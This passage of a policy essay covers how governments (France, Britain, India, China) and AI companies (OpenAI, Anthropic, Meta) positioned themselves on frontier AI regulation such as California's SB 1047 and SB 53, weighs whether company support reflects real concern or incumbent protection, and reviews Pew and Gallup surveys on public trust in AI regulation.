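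### What other governments want

#### France and Britain

Macron has become more cautious since the Paris summit. In Évian he welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier models, but called the order against Anthropic "strictly nationalist". He urged the G7 democracies to regulate together and share access, and promised more money for French AI in case that failed. In November he brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call. France would benefit from such cooperation because it is home to Mistral AI and also needs American models.

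Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI executives were right to admit "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek one set of global standards, according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. Britain is taking on a leadership role that Washington has declined, although it has neither a leading AI developer nor a frontier AI law.

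#### India and China

India puts development first. The AI governance guidelines its technology ministry published in November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles and rely mainly on existing laws. This approach suits India because it wants to use AI in farming, health care and public services and does not expect to build many frontier models soon. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has also called for governance and standards, so India objects more to rules that restrict access than to rules in general.

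China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the UN should play a central role in AI governance, and he criticised "unilateralism and protectionism". A year later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) still described China as open to international oversight within the UN framework.

China currently gives up little by taking this position. The UN has no power to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and many developing countries share China's dislike of American export controls. A better test would be whether China would let foreign experts examine one of its frontier models. Amodei's plan, which combines safety talks with tighter controls on chips for China, gives Beijing an obvious reason to refuse.

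### What companies did when bills were pending

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to write safety plans, build a way to shut models down and hire outside auditors if their models cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to limit penalties in cases where no harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it requested, Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

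In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a policy proposal that Nguyen, in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, summed up as a request for freedom from state laws altogether. That August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom urging him to avoid requirements that duplicated federal or foreign ones. It noted that it planned to sign the EU's code of practice and had agreed to federal testing.

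In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that the company had lobbied against the law in 2025. Lehane's September article simply lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". He is more candid about four other Californian bills, saying that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

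| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, California, 2024 | Opposed it | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support |
| **Freeze on state AI laws**, Congress, 2025 | Had asked for relief from state laws | Amodei opposed it |
| **SB 53**, California, 2025 | Lobbied against it, later supported it and asked for more | Supported it |
| **RAISE Act**, New York, and **SB 315**, Illinois | Says it supported both | Supported both |
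| **Federal law**, proposals of 2026 | A national standard built from the state laws | A minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas |

The last row could become the two companies' main disagreement. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane calls OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national standard. He says requirements should not stay fixed, but doesn't specify how much freedom states would have once that standard is in place. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas. Under his approach, California could probably require monthly audits even if federal law required them only every six months.

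Companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. The group wants a single national framework and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, but OpenAI says it supports the Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Meta created political groups to back candidates who favour lighter rules, which is consistent with what Zuckerberg says.

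### Real concern or protection of incumbents

There are two common explanations for why AI companies ask for regulation. One is that their leaders are worried and need a law to bind their rivals as well. The other is that they want rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's Californian proposals would burden smaller developers but might also be necessary.

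Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the second case more carefully. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. He points out that bank supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it. He expects that evaluators at Anthropic would either earn Anthropic salaries, paid by its funders, or earn far less and eventually apply for a job there.

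The American Conservative adds that METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, has received money from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that charity, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the evaluators, though they do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

Support for regulation in general cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict it. Suppose you begin by thinking them equally likely. A worried company would back a certain bill 90% of the time, and a company protecting its position would back it 80% of the time. Seeing the company back the bill should raise your belief in real concern only from 50% to 53%. Now take a bill that would cost the company much of its lead, which the worried company would back 60% of the time and the other only 10%. Support for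 that bill should raise your belief to 86%. (The percentages are invented.)

By this test, Anthropic's support for a rule it already follows is weak evidence of concern. Its support for slowing down while it is ahead is also weak evidence, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' "commercial advantage". His insistence that companies stay liable for careless harm is stronger evidence, because liability could be expensive for Anthropic.

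Anthropic's conduct under existing rules is less reassuring. Zvi says that it wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its own use, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access both promised.

OpenAI's change of mind is harder to interpret. It had already adopted safeguards that it said caused "great cost and delays", so it would gain if its rivals had to do the same. A sincerely worried company would want the same law for the same reason. The timing is consistent with either a real response to the Hugging Face attack or an attempt to look responsible after it.

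Several kinds of evidence would help:

- the amendments each company requests in private, compared with its public statements;
- whether a company still wants strict rules after a rival overtakes it;
- whether it accepts evaluators that a public authority chooses and pays;
- whether it keeps supporting a bill when legislators exempt newcomers but not the company itself.

A company's motives matter much more when it asks people to trust it without a law than when legislators have a bill to consider. Legislators can judge an audit requirement by what it would prevent and whom it would burden, whoever proposed it.

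### What the public says

The surveys below used probability samples, in which researchers choose people at random from nearly the whole population. Online polls of volunteers may attract people with stronger views about AI.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025)** | About 28,000 adults in 24 countries, plus a separate American sample, in the first half of 2025 | How far people trust their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively | The median shares expressing trust were 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China |
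| **Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025)** | 5,410 American adults, August 2024 | How much confidence people have in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly | 62% had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or none in companies |
| **Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025)** | 3,128 American adults, April–May 2025 | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it quickly even with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |

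The first survey gives some support to the argument from democratic legitimacy, since in the median country most people trusted their own government to regulate AI. But that trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and Americans were about evenly divided. Only 37% in the median country trusted the United States to regulate AI, although it has the most direct power over most of the leading developers. American rules may therefore have little legitimacy abroad, even if they are good.

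Pew did not ask about companies in its 25-country survey, so the results do not show whether people prefer them to governments. The American survey covered both, and people had little confidence in either. The three-point gap between the two figures is too small to rank government and companies, particularly as one question was about regulating AI effectively and the other about developing it responsibly.

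People can also have little confidence in the government because they expect it to do too little, and still want it to have more power. In the same survey, 58% of Americans worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and only 21% that it would go too far. Gallup's respondents preferred a third party for safety testing, with 72% saying that independent experts should test AI systems.

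All three surveys took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, so opinions may have shifted. Most people also answered about AI in general, which for many meant chatbots, job applications or fake videos, and not about whether a regulator or a developer should decide how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen. A large majority for government rules would not settle which government should write them or whether it has the staff to do it well.
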